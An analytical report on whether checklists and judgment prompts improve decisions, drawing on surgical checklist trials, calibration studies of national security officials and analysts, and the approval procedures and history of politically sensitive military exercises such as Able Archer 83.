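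The trial closest to a security crisis tested surgical teams in simulated emergencies. In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013), Alexander Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals through crises such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding, 106 in total according to HealthDay's *Checklists Up Performance in Operating-Room Crises*. Each team had written checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory in the rest. Teams were three-quarters less likely to miss key life-saving steps when they had the checklists, according to Harvard Gazette's *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises*.

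The effect on what people did under pressure was large. Most of the steps measured were the job of nurses and anaesthetists, as 2 Minute Medicine's *Surgical crisis checklists improve performance during operating room crisis simulations* notes, so the trial provides less evidence about surgeons. The researchers acknowledged, in a hospital statement carried by Medical Xpress' *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises* (2013), that teams might not follow the steps as well with real patients. Since nobody's life was at risk, the trial could not measure whether more patients would survive.

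Reviews of the WHO checklist have found mixed results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) covers 25 studies, only four of which had a comparison group over the same period. Complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that examined them and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in 4 of 18 and rose in one. The review includes the Norwegian trial and a randomised trial of 700 patients in India. In the Indian trial, 5.7 percent of patients died with the checklist and 10 percent without it, but the overall complication rate was not significantly lower.

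de Jager and colleagues report that deaths fell significantly in 75 percent of the studies from developing countries and in none of those from developed ones. Poorer hospitals may well have more missing steps to correct. The contrast is less firm than it looks, however, because the review lists under Jordan a set of results that Haynes and colleagues report for a hospital in a high-income country.

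Later work has not settled the matter. A systematic review, *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), noted that after more than a decade of use there was still little research on how teams complete the checklist and whether that affects the results. A recent trial, *Effect of a patient-driven perioperative intervention on health literacy* (Austarheim, Harris and colleagues, 2026), tested a different tool, a checklist that patients use themselves before and after surgery. It found no significant difference between patients with and without the checklist on any of nine measures of how well they could find, understand and use health information. Only about half of the 700 patients selected answered the questionnaire.

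### Why the results differ

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations after the first few months, but they may have used it less often than that. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reported that Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, thought such figures unlikely. At a Dutch hospital that had made the list mandatory, teams fully completed it in only 39 percent of operations. The odds of death were 77 percent lower than before among patients whose teams completed the whole list, and no lower among the rest.

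The Dutch figures almost certainly exaggerate the benefit of completing the list. Teams are more likely to skip it in an emergency, and emergency patients are more likely to die whatever the team does. A recent audit in Nepal, *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, found that a neurosurgical centre had not filled in the list for 38 percent of its emergency operations. Urbach and colleagues make the same point about selection, but they accept that poor use could explain their own result. Nobody measured how Ontario's teams went through the items, so that explanation remains a plausible guess.

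Training and local adaptation could also matter. At the eight pilot hospitals, researchers told each local leader where care was falling short, adapted the list to local routines and visited every site. Three of the hospitals began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran some educational programme, but the province did not require team training. If this explains the difference in results, the improvement came from the whole programme rather than the checklist alone. But training does not guarantee fewer complications. In one British study that de Jager and colleagues reviewed, orthopaedic teams received a course and weeks of coaching, and their complication rate rose from 21.5 to 26.8 percent while the rate in a comparison group fell slightly.

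Some of the variation may come from how researchers count complications and what journals publish. A safety campaign can make staff record complications they used to ignore, which would hide a real improvement. Haynes and colleagues argue that their data collectors, if anything, got better at spotting complications during the study, so the true benefit could be larger than they reported. Publication bias exaggerates the benefit, because some of the thousands of hospitals adopting the list will improve by luck, and those are the most likely to publish their results. Urbach and colleagues avoided this bias by including almost every hospital in the province.

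Regression to the mean may also explain some of the improvement. An unusually bad result is partly bad luck, so the next result tends to be better even if nothing changes. The pilot hospital that started worst improved most, with surgical infections falling from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. Luck may have contributed, but correct use of antibiotics there also rose from 30 to 96 percent, which is a good medical reason for fewer infections. Across the other seven hospitals, complications still fell from about 10 to about 7 percent, so regression to the mean explains little of the overall result.

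Taken together, the studies show that the checklist is likely to bring a moderate benefit where hospitals put real effort into introducing it. Simply ordering staff to use it is unlikely to halve deaths.

### What carries over to security decisions

Parts of a security decision resemble surgery in that they involve necessary steps that people can forget. Before a naval exercise, for example, someone has to warn merchant ships, obtain legal approval and confirm that the telephone line to the rival's headquarters works. The evidence from surgery and aviation gives good reason to expect that a checklist will reduce such omissions.

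The evidence from surgery and aviation gives much less reason to expect checklists to improve answers about how a rival will react, which nobody in the room can confirm, than answers the staff can check. Degani and Wiener describe a cockpit checklist as a series of independent items to verify in order, but the answers to questions about a military exercise affect one another. Moving the exercise 200 miles south might reassure the rival, worry an ally and use up fuel that the staff had set aside for something else.

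Officials may also disagree about what counts as success, whereas everyone in an operating room wants the patient to live. And a rival can adapt to the list, as Powell feared, which bacteria do not do during an operation.

A checklist can be useful even for rare events. Any one clinician rarely faces cardiac arrest during surgery, and the simulated crises suggest that a list helps most people through an event they seldom see. But large hospitals handle such crises often, so medicine has learned which steps save lives. A government considering sanctions against a nuclear-armed state has only a handful of earlier cases, and experts still argue about what worked in them. Even in aviation, where engineers understand the machine, effective emergency checklists are extremely challenging to write, according to Burian (2006) in *Design Guidance for Emergency and Abnormal Checklists in Aviation*.

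A poor checklist is hard to detect when feedback is slow. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* cites a hospital programme in which staff could see that their work was reducing catheter infections. The average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months.

Measuring a checklist's effect on military exercises could take decades. Suppose that one exercise in ten provokes a dangerous response and that a checklist halves that rate. Researchers would need about 430 exercises with the checklist and 430 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A navy that held 30 comparable exercises a year would need almost 29 years, and its ships, government and rival would all change during that time.

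Regression to the mean is also a bigger problem for governments than for the eight hospitals, which the researchers chose mainly for their geographic spread. Governments tend to write their checklists after a disaster, as Washington did after Beirut and London did after Iraq. The next operation was likely to go better than the one that prompted the list, even without the list.

The findings about misuse should carry over best, because they concern people working through a form under time pressure. They may apply even more strongly to security staff, because their answers can be harder to check. If a pilot answers "flaps set" without looking, a colleague can catch the error by checking the indicator. But when a staff officer writes that the rival will regard an exercise as routine, a reader cannot tell from the form whether the officer spent a week consulting specialists or copied last year's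 answer. A defence ministry could therefore report, like Ontario's hospitals, that staff completed nearly every checklist, and still not know whether anyone had thought about the answers.

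## Do prompts improve the judgment of national security officials?

Researchers can test officials' judgment by asking them how likely statements are to be true and comparing the answers with the facts. In the largest study of this kind, officials were far too sure of their answers, and a two-minute briefing made them a little more accurate. An hour of training improved volunteers' forecasts, but a well-known method for intelligence analysts did not make analysts more accurate in a randomised test. No one in these experiments was asked to approve or reject an operation.

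### How overconfident are officials?

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Jeffrey Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 officials at four military education institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries. About three-quarters were serving in the military, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other departments. Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true, for a total of 63,130 estimates. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

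Friedman found overconfidence in all 19 groups he surveyed, among both soldiers and civilians. Statements that officials rated 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time. When officials were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers, as statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 percent of the time. Members of the public who took the same survey as one American group were about as overconfident, so a career in security seems to do little to prevent overconfidence.

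Friedman scored each official with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose an officer rates each of ten statements 90 percent likely to be true, and six of them are. Each true statement adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and each false one adds (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81. The total is 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.30, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.33. The table compares this score with those for two less confident answers to the same ten statements.

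| Answer given to all ten statements | Score for each true statement | Score for each false statement | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60 percent | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The officer had some idea which statements were true, but would still have scored better by answering 50 percent to everything. The same was true of most real officials. The officials' average score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time. They could generally tell which statements were more likely to be true, so their main problem was overconfidence. Friedman calculates that 96 percent of them would have improved their scores by making every estimate less certain.

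### Better judgment or just less confidence?

To test a remedy, Friedman randomly assigned 689 officials to see a short briefing before the survey and 643 to start without it. The briefing explained that earlier participants had been overconfident, showed a graph of their results, and said that almost all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain. Officials spent an average of two minutes on it. Their Brier scores, for which lower is better, averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance and is about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary between people.

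The average estimate was 28 percentage points away from 50 percent without the briefing and 23 points away with it, so an official who would have said 78 percent might say 73 instead. Friedman attributes 91 percent of the improvement to this drop in certainty, so there is little sign that the briefing helped officials tell true statements from false ones. Even with the briefing, their average score was worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50 percent every time.

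The briefing told officials how to do better on the test they were about to take, and they took it only once. They may not have been any more careful a month later in a planning meeting, where their judgments weren't scored. Friedman treats the results as a measure of intuition, because officials put more effort into real decisions than into surveys. He argues that intuition still matters because first impressions influence later analysis and officials often have to decide quickly and under stress.

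A longer course had a similar effect on professional analysts. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) studied 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took a commercial online course lasting three to four hours. The course taught them to compare each estimate with a bet. An analyst who feels 80 percent sure of an answer imagines that she can win $1,000 either by being right or by spinning a wheel that pays out 80 percent of the time. If she would rather spin the wheel, she is less than 80 percent sure and should lower her estimate. The course also included repeated tests with feedback.

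Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about the populations of large cities and said how sure they were. For each of another 20 cities, they gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the population. Their ranges were much too narrow before the course and more realistic afterward. But the analysts were already underconfident on the true-or-false questions, and they became more so.

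Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence, without making analysts better at judging how much they knew. Their study had no comparison group, so practice could explain part of the change. Friedman cites the course as a success and does not mention the result on the true-or-false questions.

Lower confidence does not help people who are already too cautious, as some analysts are. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored more than 1,500 forecasts from about six years of real Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts separated likely events from unlikely ones well, and their probabilities were well calibrated. They were slightly underconfident, the opposite of what Friedman found in his survey. Friedman also cites an analysis of 199 judgments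 about nuclear proliferation in US intelligence estimates, which were overconfident at first and improved over time.

Analysts may hedge in written reports to avoid blame, which they had no reason to do in an anonymous survey. A prompt that tells everyone to be less certain could therefore improve a commander's first guess but make an intelligence report less useful. In a 2018 critique that Kelly and Mandel cite, Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues similarly argued that people can err in either direction and that intelligence agencies often assume they know which direction it is.

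The best evidence that training can do more than lower confidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. The project recruited volunteer forecasters through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and blogs. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that randomly assigned these volunteers to either a training module of up to an hour or no training. The volunteers then spent about nine months forecasting events, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The trained forecasters were more accurate in all four years, by 6 to 12 percent.

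In the first year, one version of the training taught probability, including how to start from a comparison class by asking how often similar events have happened before. Another version resembled the training that intelligence analysts already received, and taught people to question their assumptions and think through best-case and worst-case scenarios. The probability training improved scores by 10 percent, and the scenario training improved them by 11 percent. This is encouraging for checklists, since many of their items are scenario prompts.

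The trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each year, so the effect lasted much longer than a single sitting. Lower confidence is unlikely to fully explain it. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that forecasters were only about 3 percent overconfident to begin with, and that training and teamwork together reduced this to 1 percent. Chang and colleagues report that training also improved resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not.

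In the first and third years, part of the gain seems to have come from practice, because trained forecasters made more forecasts on each question. Staff who fill in a checklist only once would miss that benefit. The results also cover only volunteers who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so they were unusually keen. Busy officials whose ministry requires them to take the same course may gain less.

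### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies use structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods meant to stop analysts from jumping to conclusions. A 2004 US law made them mandatory after intelligence failures over the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

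The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst then scores how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), adds up only the negative scores, and chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) uses made-up scores to show what is wrong with this rule. The scores could come from five reports on whether a rival's troops are training or preparing to attack. Training scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and an attack scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The technique ranks an attack as more likely because it counts only the negative scores, −1 for an attack and −2 for training, and ignores the four reports that strongly support training.

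Mandel and colleagues tested the technique on 50 British analysts, who averaged 14 months in the job. Half, chosen at random, learned the technique in a half-day session and then had to use it. The rest worked in their own way and took the session afterwards. All 50 had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and had 12 clues, such as the man's age and the languages he spoke.

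The task had a right answer, which can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior odds. The rule multiplies each tribe's share of the population by the probability that a member would match all the clues. The clues fit the Acanda slightly better than the Conda, but the Conda make up 30 percent of the population and the Acanda only 5 percent, so the man is much more likely to be a Conda. If the clues are independent, the probabilities are 46 percent for the Conda and 8 percent for the Acanda, with the other two tribes in between.

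Analysts who used the technique missed the correct probabilities by 26 percentage points on average, and those who didn't use it missed by 21. The difference could be due to chance. Random answers would have missed by 33 points, so neither group did very well.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work from the same experiment. Nine of the 25 analysts who used the technique chose the right tribe, as did 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer. Only 3 of the 25 who used the technique considered the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 of the 25 who did not use it. The technique gives no guidance on such background rates, which may be why most of its users left them out.

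The technique changed how analysts worked, but their answers were no better. Of the 25 who used it, 23 listed all the relevant evidence, compared with 17 in the other group. Fifteen checked whether their conclusion would survive a change in their assumptions, compared with only one in the other group. Users of the technique were also much better at judging which clues were useful. However, only five of them followed its rule of counting just the evidence against each tribe, and nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own table.

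Fifty people are too few to rule out a small benefit or harm. The task also named all four tribes, so it could not show whether the technique helps analysts think of explanations they would otherwise miss, which may be where it is most useful. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why the technique should do better on real cases, where evidence is incomplete and sometimes deliberately misleading. That seems plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

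The version that Britain's Cabinet Office taught to the intelligence community had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias, and six experiments together show little or no benefit. David Mandel worked on much of this research and co-wrote the 2018 critique of structured techniques, so tests by other researchers, such as the one of the Cabinet Office version, are especially useful.

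### Asking the question both ways

The way a question is worded can also bias the answer. Friedman wrote two opposite versions of each of 280 questions and gave each official one version at random. For example, some officials estimated the chances that Boko Haram, a Nigerian armed group, had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chances that ISIS had killed more. Only one of these can be true, so the two average answers should add up to 100 percent. They added up to 110 percent on average, and to more than 100 percent for 244 of the 280 questions. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons a statement might be true than reasons it might be false.

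If a checklist asks how likely the rival is to see an exercise as routine, the answers will probably be more reassuring than if it asks how likely the rival is to see a threat. Friedman recommends dividing the probability among several possibilities. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. If the analysts had had to give a probability for each possible use, they might have taken the rocket explanation more seriously.

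Simply listing more possibilities, however, can make analysts' probabilities less consistent. In the experiment with the four tribes, the probabilities that analysts gave added up to 154 percent on average without the technique and 177 percent with it. When the form asked whether the man was friendly or hostile, the two answers totaled almost exactly 100 percent. People apparently notice that the probabilities of two opposites must add up to 100 percent but overlook this when there are four options.

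Adjusting an analyst's probabilities so that they add up to 100 percent makes them more accurate. For example, if an analyst gives the four tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, the total is 120, and subtracting 5 points from each brings it down to 100. Mandel and colleagues found that this kind of correction reduced the average error by 35 percent. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61 percent, and groups of only two or three achieved most of the benefit of averaging.

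Part of that benefit comes from averaging itself, which also reduced the error of randomly generated answers. But averaging real analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random answers did not do. A planning staff could copy the method with very little effort. Three people would write down separate estimates before discussing the plan, and someone would adjust each person's estimates to add up to 100 and then average the three sets.

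### Considering the opposite, pre-mortems and red teams

Other prompts ask people to argue against their own view. Lord, Lepper and Preston ran experiments on this in 1984, with students rather than officials. Students who imagined how they would have reacted if a piece of evidence had pointed the other way became less inclined to dismiss evidence that conflicted with their beliefs, according to Dhami and colleagues. Dhami and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Carey Morewedge and colleagues, in which one session of a video game about confirmation bias reduced biases for at least two months.

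In Friedman's survey, officials were about as overconfident as the public, so a prompt that works on students might well work on them. But officials have more to lose than students in a laboratory by taking the other side seriously. An official who has spent three months on a plan, and whose minister is waiting for it, has good reasons to answer the question quickly and move on.

In a pre-mortem, a method developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. The Canadian analysts learned a version for estimates, in which they assumed that their answer was wrong and looked for plausible reasons. An analyst estimating the population of Toronto, for example, might realise that she knows little about the city and widen her range. The pre-mortem was only one part of the course, so its separate effect cannot be determined from the results. Kelly and Mandel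 suspect that it could lower confidence even in people whose confidence is already right or too low, since they look only for reasons their estimate might be wrong.

A pre-mortem could still help in a way that the tests did not measure, by revealing a specific fault that the staff can fix. For example, a naval planner who imagines a collision with a rival's ship might remember that nobody has tested the telephone line to the rival's headquarters. The staff could then test the line, even if the planner's estimate of the risk stayed the same.

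A red team is a group assigned to challenge a plan or argue the adversary's side. None of the experiments above tested one, but some research on groups is relevant. According to studies that Friedman reviews, groups can reduce their members' biases, particularly when members hold different views and share information the others lack, but groups whose members think alike can make those biases worse. If that applies to red teams, one made up of the planners' own colleagues may add little, while one that includes a specialist on the rival's navy has a better chance of finding a mistake.

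In the final year of the forecasting tournament, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles from their training they had used. Forecasts that used comparison classes were more accurate than forecasts with no box ticked, but forecasts that used "other perspectives" were less accurate. Considering the main political players and their preferences made no significant difference. Chang and colleagues caution against dismissing the other principles, because they designed the training as a whole.

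These are only correlations, because the forecasters chose which principles to use. Ticking a box is also very different from consulting someone who has studied a foreign navy for ten years. Even so, there is a case for adding a factual question to the usual one about perceptions. A form could ask both how the rival will see the exercise and what it did during the last ten exercises near its coast.

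### From better estimates to different decisions

A shift in an official's estimate changes a decision only if it crosses the point at which the official would choose differently. Suppose a commander will cancel an exercise if the chance of a dangerous response is above 25 percent. The average shift in Friedman's experiment was 5 points towards 50 percent. That shift would raise an estimate of 22 percent to 27 percent, and she would cancel. It would raise an estimate of 10 percent to only 15 percent, and the exercise would go ahead.

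Less confidence can also make people bolder. If a commander thinks a rescue mission has a 22 percent chance of success, the same shift would raise his estimate to 27 percent. If he considers a one-in-four chance good enough, he would then launch a mission he would otherwise have refused. Training officials in probability will therefore not necessarily make their decisions more cautious.

The evidence that training can improve probability estimates is fairly strong, although much of it comes from volunteers, and some of the gain among officials came simply from lower confidence. The evidence that prompts change security decisions is much weaker. To test this directly, researchers could give a prompt to a random half of the officers in a wargame or staff-college exercise and compare the operations that each half approved. Without that comparison, the case for prompts depends on officials acting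 on their better estimates, which they don't always do. President Bush, for example, invaded Iraq after Powell had warned him about what would follow.

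## What should planners ask before a military exercise?

Since at least the 1990s, American commanders have had to describe in writing how others might see a politically sensitive exercise before the White House approves it. Few other military decisions have a similar standing requirement. Examples of exercises that planners changed because of it are harder to find. Historians still disagree about the best-known scare over an exercise, NATO's Able Archer 83, and statistical studies suggest that most exercises do not lead to escalation.

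### How an exercise alarms a rival

An exercise uses the same troops, aircraft and radio messages as an attack, so a rival has to rely on other signs to tell them apart. Sometimes a rival is right to suspect an attack. In February 2022 Russia said that its forces in Belarus were there for an exercise and would go home afterwards, but days later they invaded Ukraine.

*Exercises and Adversaries* (Garrett, Ford and colleagues, 2016), a study by Texas A&M University students for RAND, collected data on more than 200 exercises held since 1969. The students argue that an exercise looks more threatening the closer it is to the rival, the larger its forces are and the less the rival knows about it in advance. A threatening exercise may lead to protests and a colder relationship if existing relations are tolerable, or set off a crisis if they are already hostile.

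Rivals often responded with exercises of their own, but crises were rare. The students relied on press releases and news reports, and they chose their detailed cases because those exercises had ended badly. Their framework therefore explains some failures, but they haven't shown that it can identify dangerous exercises in advance.

One of those cases shows how an approval can go out of date. NATO announced Steadfast Jazz, an exercise in Poland and the Baltic states, in 2011, when relations with Russia were fairly good. By 2013, when 6,000 personnel took part, relations had soured, and a Russian defence official complained of "the chill of the Cold War". Garrett and colleagues suggest that NATO could have held the exercise further from Russia's border, as it did with the much larger Trident Juncture in Spain and Portugal in 2015. But they also list Trident Juncture as a case of tit-for-tat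 exercises, so distance did not solve the problem.

Even a small exercise can cause alarm if it has nuclear elements, and planners may not realise that theirs does. In *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Wan (2026) describes how closely conventional and nuclear forces now overlap. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with 117 drones, and an estimated 10 to 13 of the bombers it disabled could also carry nuclear weapons. Rehearsing conventional strikes on airfields could therefore look like practice for disarming a nuclear power. Wan adds that ministries in one government may assess the same act differently, so planners who ask how a rival will react may need more than one answer.

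### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO staffs spent five days practising how to request and authorise the use of nuclear weapons in a European war. The exercise, Able Archer, was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters exchange messages but do not move the forces they command. According to Garrett and colleagues, it involved only a few hundred people.

NATO held the exercise regularly, but the 1983 version had new features, including a new format for coded messages and a simulated rise through every level of alert. It also followed large manoeuvres for which the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

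The timing made matters worse because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. Since 1981 the KGB had also been running RYaN, a programme to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack.

The original plan gave President Reagan and other senior officials a part in the exercise. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later said that he had removed the president because he was worried about the Soviet reaction. If he remembered correctly, concern about Soviet perceptions led him to change the exercise before it began. But he seems to have considered those perceptions on his own initiative, not because a form required him to.

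Much of the evidence of Soviet fear concerns the air force. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for US air forces in Europe, reported that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on alert and that some had loaded nuclear bombs. He had advised against raising the American alert in response, before he knew how serious the Soviet measures were. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews the work of US intelligence agencies, concluded that the Soviet leadership's fear had probably been genuine. Its report was secret until 2015.

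Others think the story is exaggerated. In May 1984 a US intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war, although the advisory board later criticised the estimate as too confident. The historian Simon Miles used Warsaw Pact archives to argue in 2020 that Soviet and allied intelligence knew the Able Archer series well and recognised that the 1983 event was an exercise. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior officer on the Soviet General Staff at the time, told an American journalist that he did not remember Able Archer.

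RYaN's reports are weak evidence of what anyone believed. RYaN was in effect a checklist of warning signs, such as lights burning late in government buildings, that Moscow told KGB officers in London to watch for. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was spying for Britain, his colleagues sent in alarming reports that they did not believe, to satisfy headquarters.

The disagreement is largely about what the alert meant. Soviet commanders might have ordered it because they expected an attack, or because an exercise would be good cover for one and they saw little harm in being ready. There is fairly strong evidence that air units took unusual precautions, but much weaker evidence that leaders in Moscow expected war. The precautions alone are a serious matter for planners, because aircraft armed with nuclear bombs and ready to take off create a risk of accidents even if nobody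 expects a war. NATO also did not understand at the time what its exercise had set off.

### Rules between governments

The main European rules on exercises are in the Vienna Document, a set of commitments among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The current version dates from 2011. A government must give 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and must invite foreign observers if it involves 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Lower thresholds apply to amphibious and parachute landings.

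Planners have to state the exercise's purpose, dates, location and forces, but they don't have to state how a neighbour might interpret it. Other governments can ask questions and send observers, but they cannot stop the exercise.

Governments can also avoid the rules by keeping their declared troop numbers below the thresholds. Russia declared 12,700 troops for its Zapad exercise with Belarus in 2017, just short of the level that requires observers, and Western governments believed the real figure was several times higher. Snap exercises avoid advance notice, because if commanders call out troops without warning them, the government need not notify others until the exercise starts. Garrett and colleagues count more than 18 large Russian snap exercises in three years, some with over 100,000 personnel.

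The Vienna Document remains formally in force, but governments no longer learn much from it about Russia's army, the one they worry about most. In February 2022, Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activity to ask Russia to explain its build-up around Ukraine, but Russia did not. In 2023, Russia stopped taking part in the annual exchange of military information.

Some of the document's practices have continued since that breakdown. Before Zapad 2025, Belarus said it would cut troop numbers by about half and move the main manoeuvres away from its western border. It also invited foreign observers, and American officers attended that September. Poland still closed its border with Belarus, partly because Russian drones had entered its airspace two days before the exercise began. Belarus was probably trying to improve relations with Washington, which may explain the changes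 better than the document's rules do.

A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union governs how their ships and aircraft operate near each other at sea. Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and each government should give three to five days' warning of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. A fleet can comply with these rules and still hold an exercise in an alarming place. The rules also do not always restrain pilots. In 2016, Russian attack jets flew within about 30 feet of an American destroyer that was practising helicopter landings with Poland in the Baltic.

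Failing to give notice can endanger people outside the dispute. In February 2025, Chinese warships held a live-fire drill in the Tasman Sea with so little warning that Australian air traffic controllers learned of it from an airline pilot, and dozens of flights changed course.

### How Washington approves sensitive exercises

The American procedure comes closest to a pre-decision checklist. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's joint training manual, *CJCSM 3500.03D* (2012), requires a Significant Military Exercise Brief for any exercise whose location, size, scenario, participants, visibility or timing makes it politically sensitive. The regional command fills in 22 items. The Joint Staff then coordinates the brief with other parts of the government, and the template has space for the State Department's assessment. The National Security Council staff makes the final decision on the president's behalf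 to approve the exercise, reject it or require changes.

Several items would have been useful in 1983. Planners must say whether the exercise has happened before and what has changed since. They list political, cultural and military events that fall around the same time, along with other exercises and major troop movements in the area. They must also list "possible adverse interpretations or reactions".

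The next item is for messages to counter those interpretations. This leads planners who expect to alarm a rival towards explaining the exercise better, and the checklist has no item on whether a different location or a smaller force would serve the same purpose. Planners must estimate the diplomatic harm and financial cost of cancelling, but not of going ahead. In the manual's sample assessment, the command recommends proceeding because the benefits outweigh a possible adverse reaction by "country X".

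The timing also favours approval. The brief is due 50 days before the critical cancellation date, the last day on which the government can call off the exercise without severe political, financial or military disruption. That date normally falls 7 to 30 days before the start. By the time the brief reaches the White House, planners have chosen the scenario and the forces, so the brief, like the Dutch letter to parliament, may mainly justify a choice already made. Diplomats can consider the political consequences earlier, because commands must tell the American embassy before they make firm proposals to a foreign military.

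The manual contains a standard letter of apology for briefs that arrive at least ten days late. In it, the signing general acknowledges that several commands have been late and that this has drawn scrutiny from the White House. The general also states that no exercise in the Joint Chiefs' programme has been cancelled or delayed because of a late brief. If that was accurate, commanders had little reason to fear missing the deadline.

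An older version, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSM 3500.03* (1996), had a separate item for the simulated use of nuclear weapons, where planners were to describe any political implications they expected. The 2012 list has no such item, so a planner could complete it without mentioning simulated nuclear use, the feature of Able Archer that caused the most concern.

Publicity rules can make it harder to reassure a rival. Under the Department of Defense's *Development of Proposed Public Affairs Guidance (PPAG)* (1991), commands normally announce an exercise only after the White House has approved it and the cancellation date has passed, which may leave as little as a week's notice. They can ask to announce it earlier to stop speculation that the build-up is real. A private notice to the rival's government could solve the same problem without a press release.

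### Have these checks changed any exercises?

Governments have changed and cancelled exercises, but diplomacy usually explains these decisions better than a planning form does. According to a briefing prepared for the Joint Chiefs of Staff in August 1983, planners had removed the fighting from the post-nuclear phase of Night Train 84, an American exercise, because of political sensitivities. Senior officers still found the scenario too sensitive and wanted it to reflect defence policy better. It is unclear from the briefing whether they were worried about Moscow, allies or voters, and nothing in it links the change to a Significant Military Exercise Brief.

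Military exercises have been part of the bargaining with North Korea for decades. In January 1992 the United States and South Korea cancelled that year's Team Spirit, their largest joint exercise, and North Korea signed an agreement on nuclear inspections the same month. When the allies revived Team Spirit in March 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it was also resisting demands to inspect two suspected nuclear sites. In August 2025 the allies postponed about half of the 40 or so field drills in another exercise, Ulchi Freedom Shield, citing hot weather. South Korea's new government was also trying to restart talks with the North at the time. Kim Jong Un condemned the exercise despite the postponements.

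The White House may also have sent back briefs that nobody outside the government has seen, because quietly altered exercises and cancelled deployments leave little public evidence.

### Do exercises provoke or deter?

Kuo and Blankenship (2022), in *Deterrence and Restraint*, studied joint exercises from 1973 to 2003 using data on pairs of states. They found that joint exercises in general did not escalate conflict, and exercises with formal allies made escalation less likely. They used a two-stage model, a common way to account for the possibility that states may hold exercises because they already expect trouble. They argue that an exercise deters the adversary, while an alliance treaty limits how much support the partner can expect. A partner without a treaty may infer more support from an exercise and take bigger risks.

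Averages like these can hide rare disasters. States began a joint exercise about every nine days, which works out to nearly 1,300 over the 31 years. One or two frightening cases would barely change the average, and a scare might not count as escalation if leaders stepped back in time. Planners may also have cancelled or toned down the most provocative exercises, which would make exercises in general look safer than they are.

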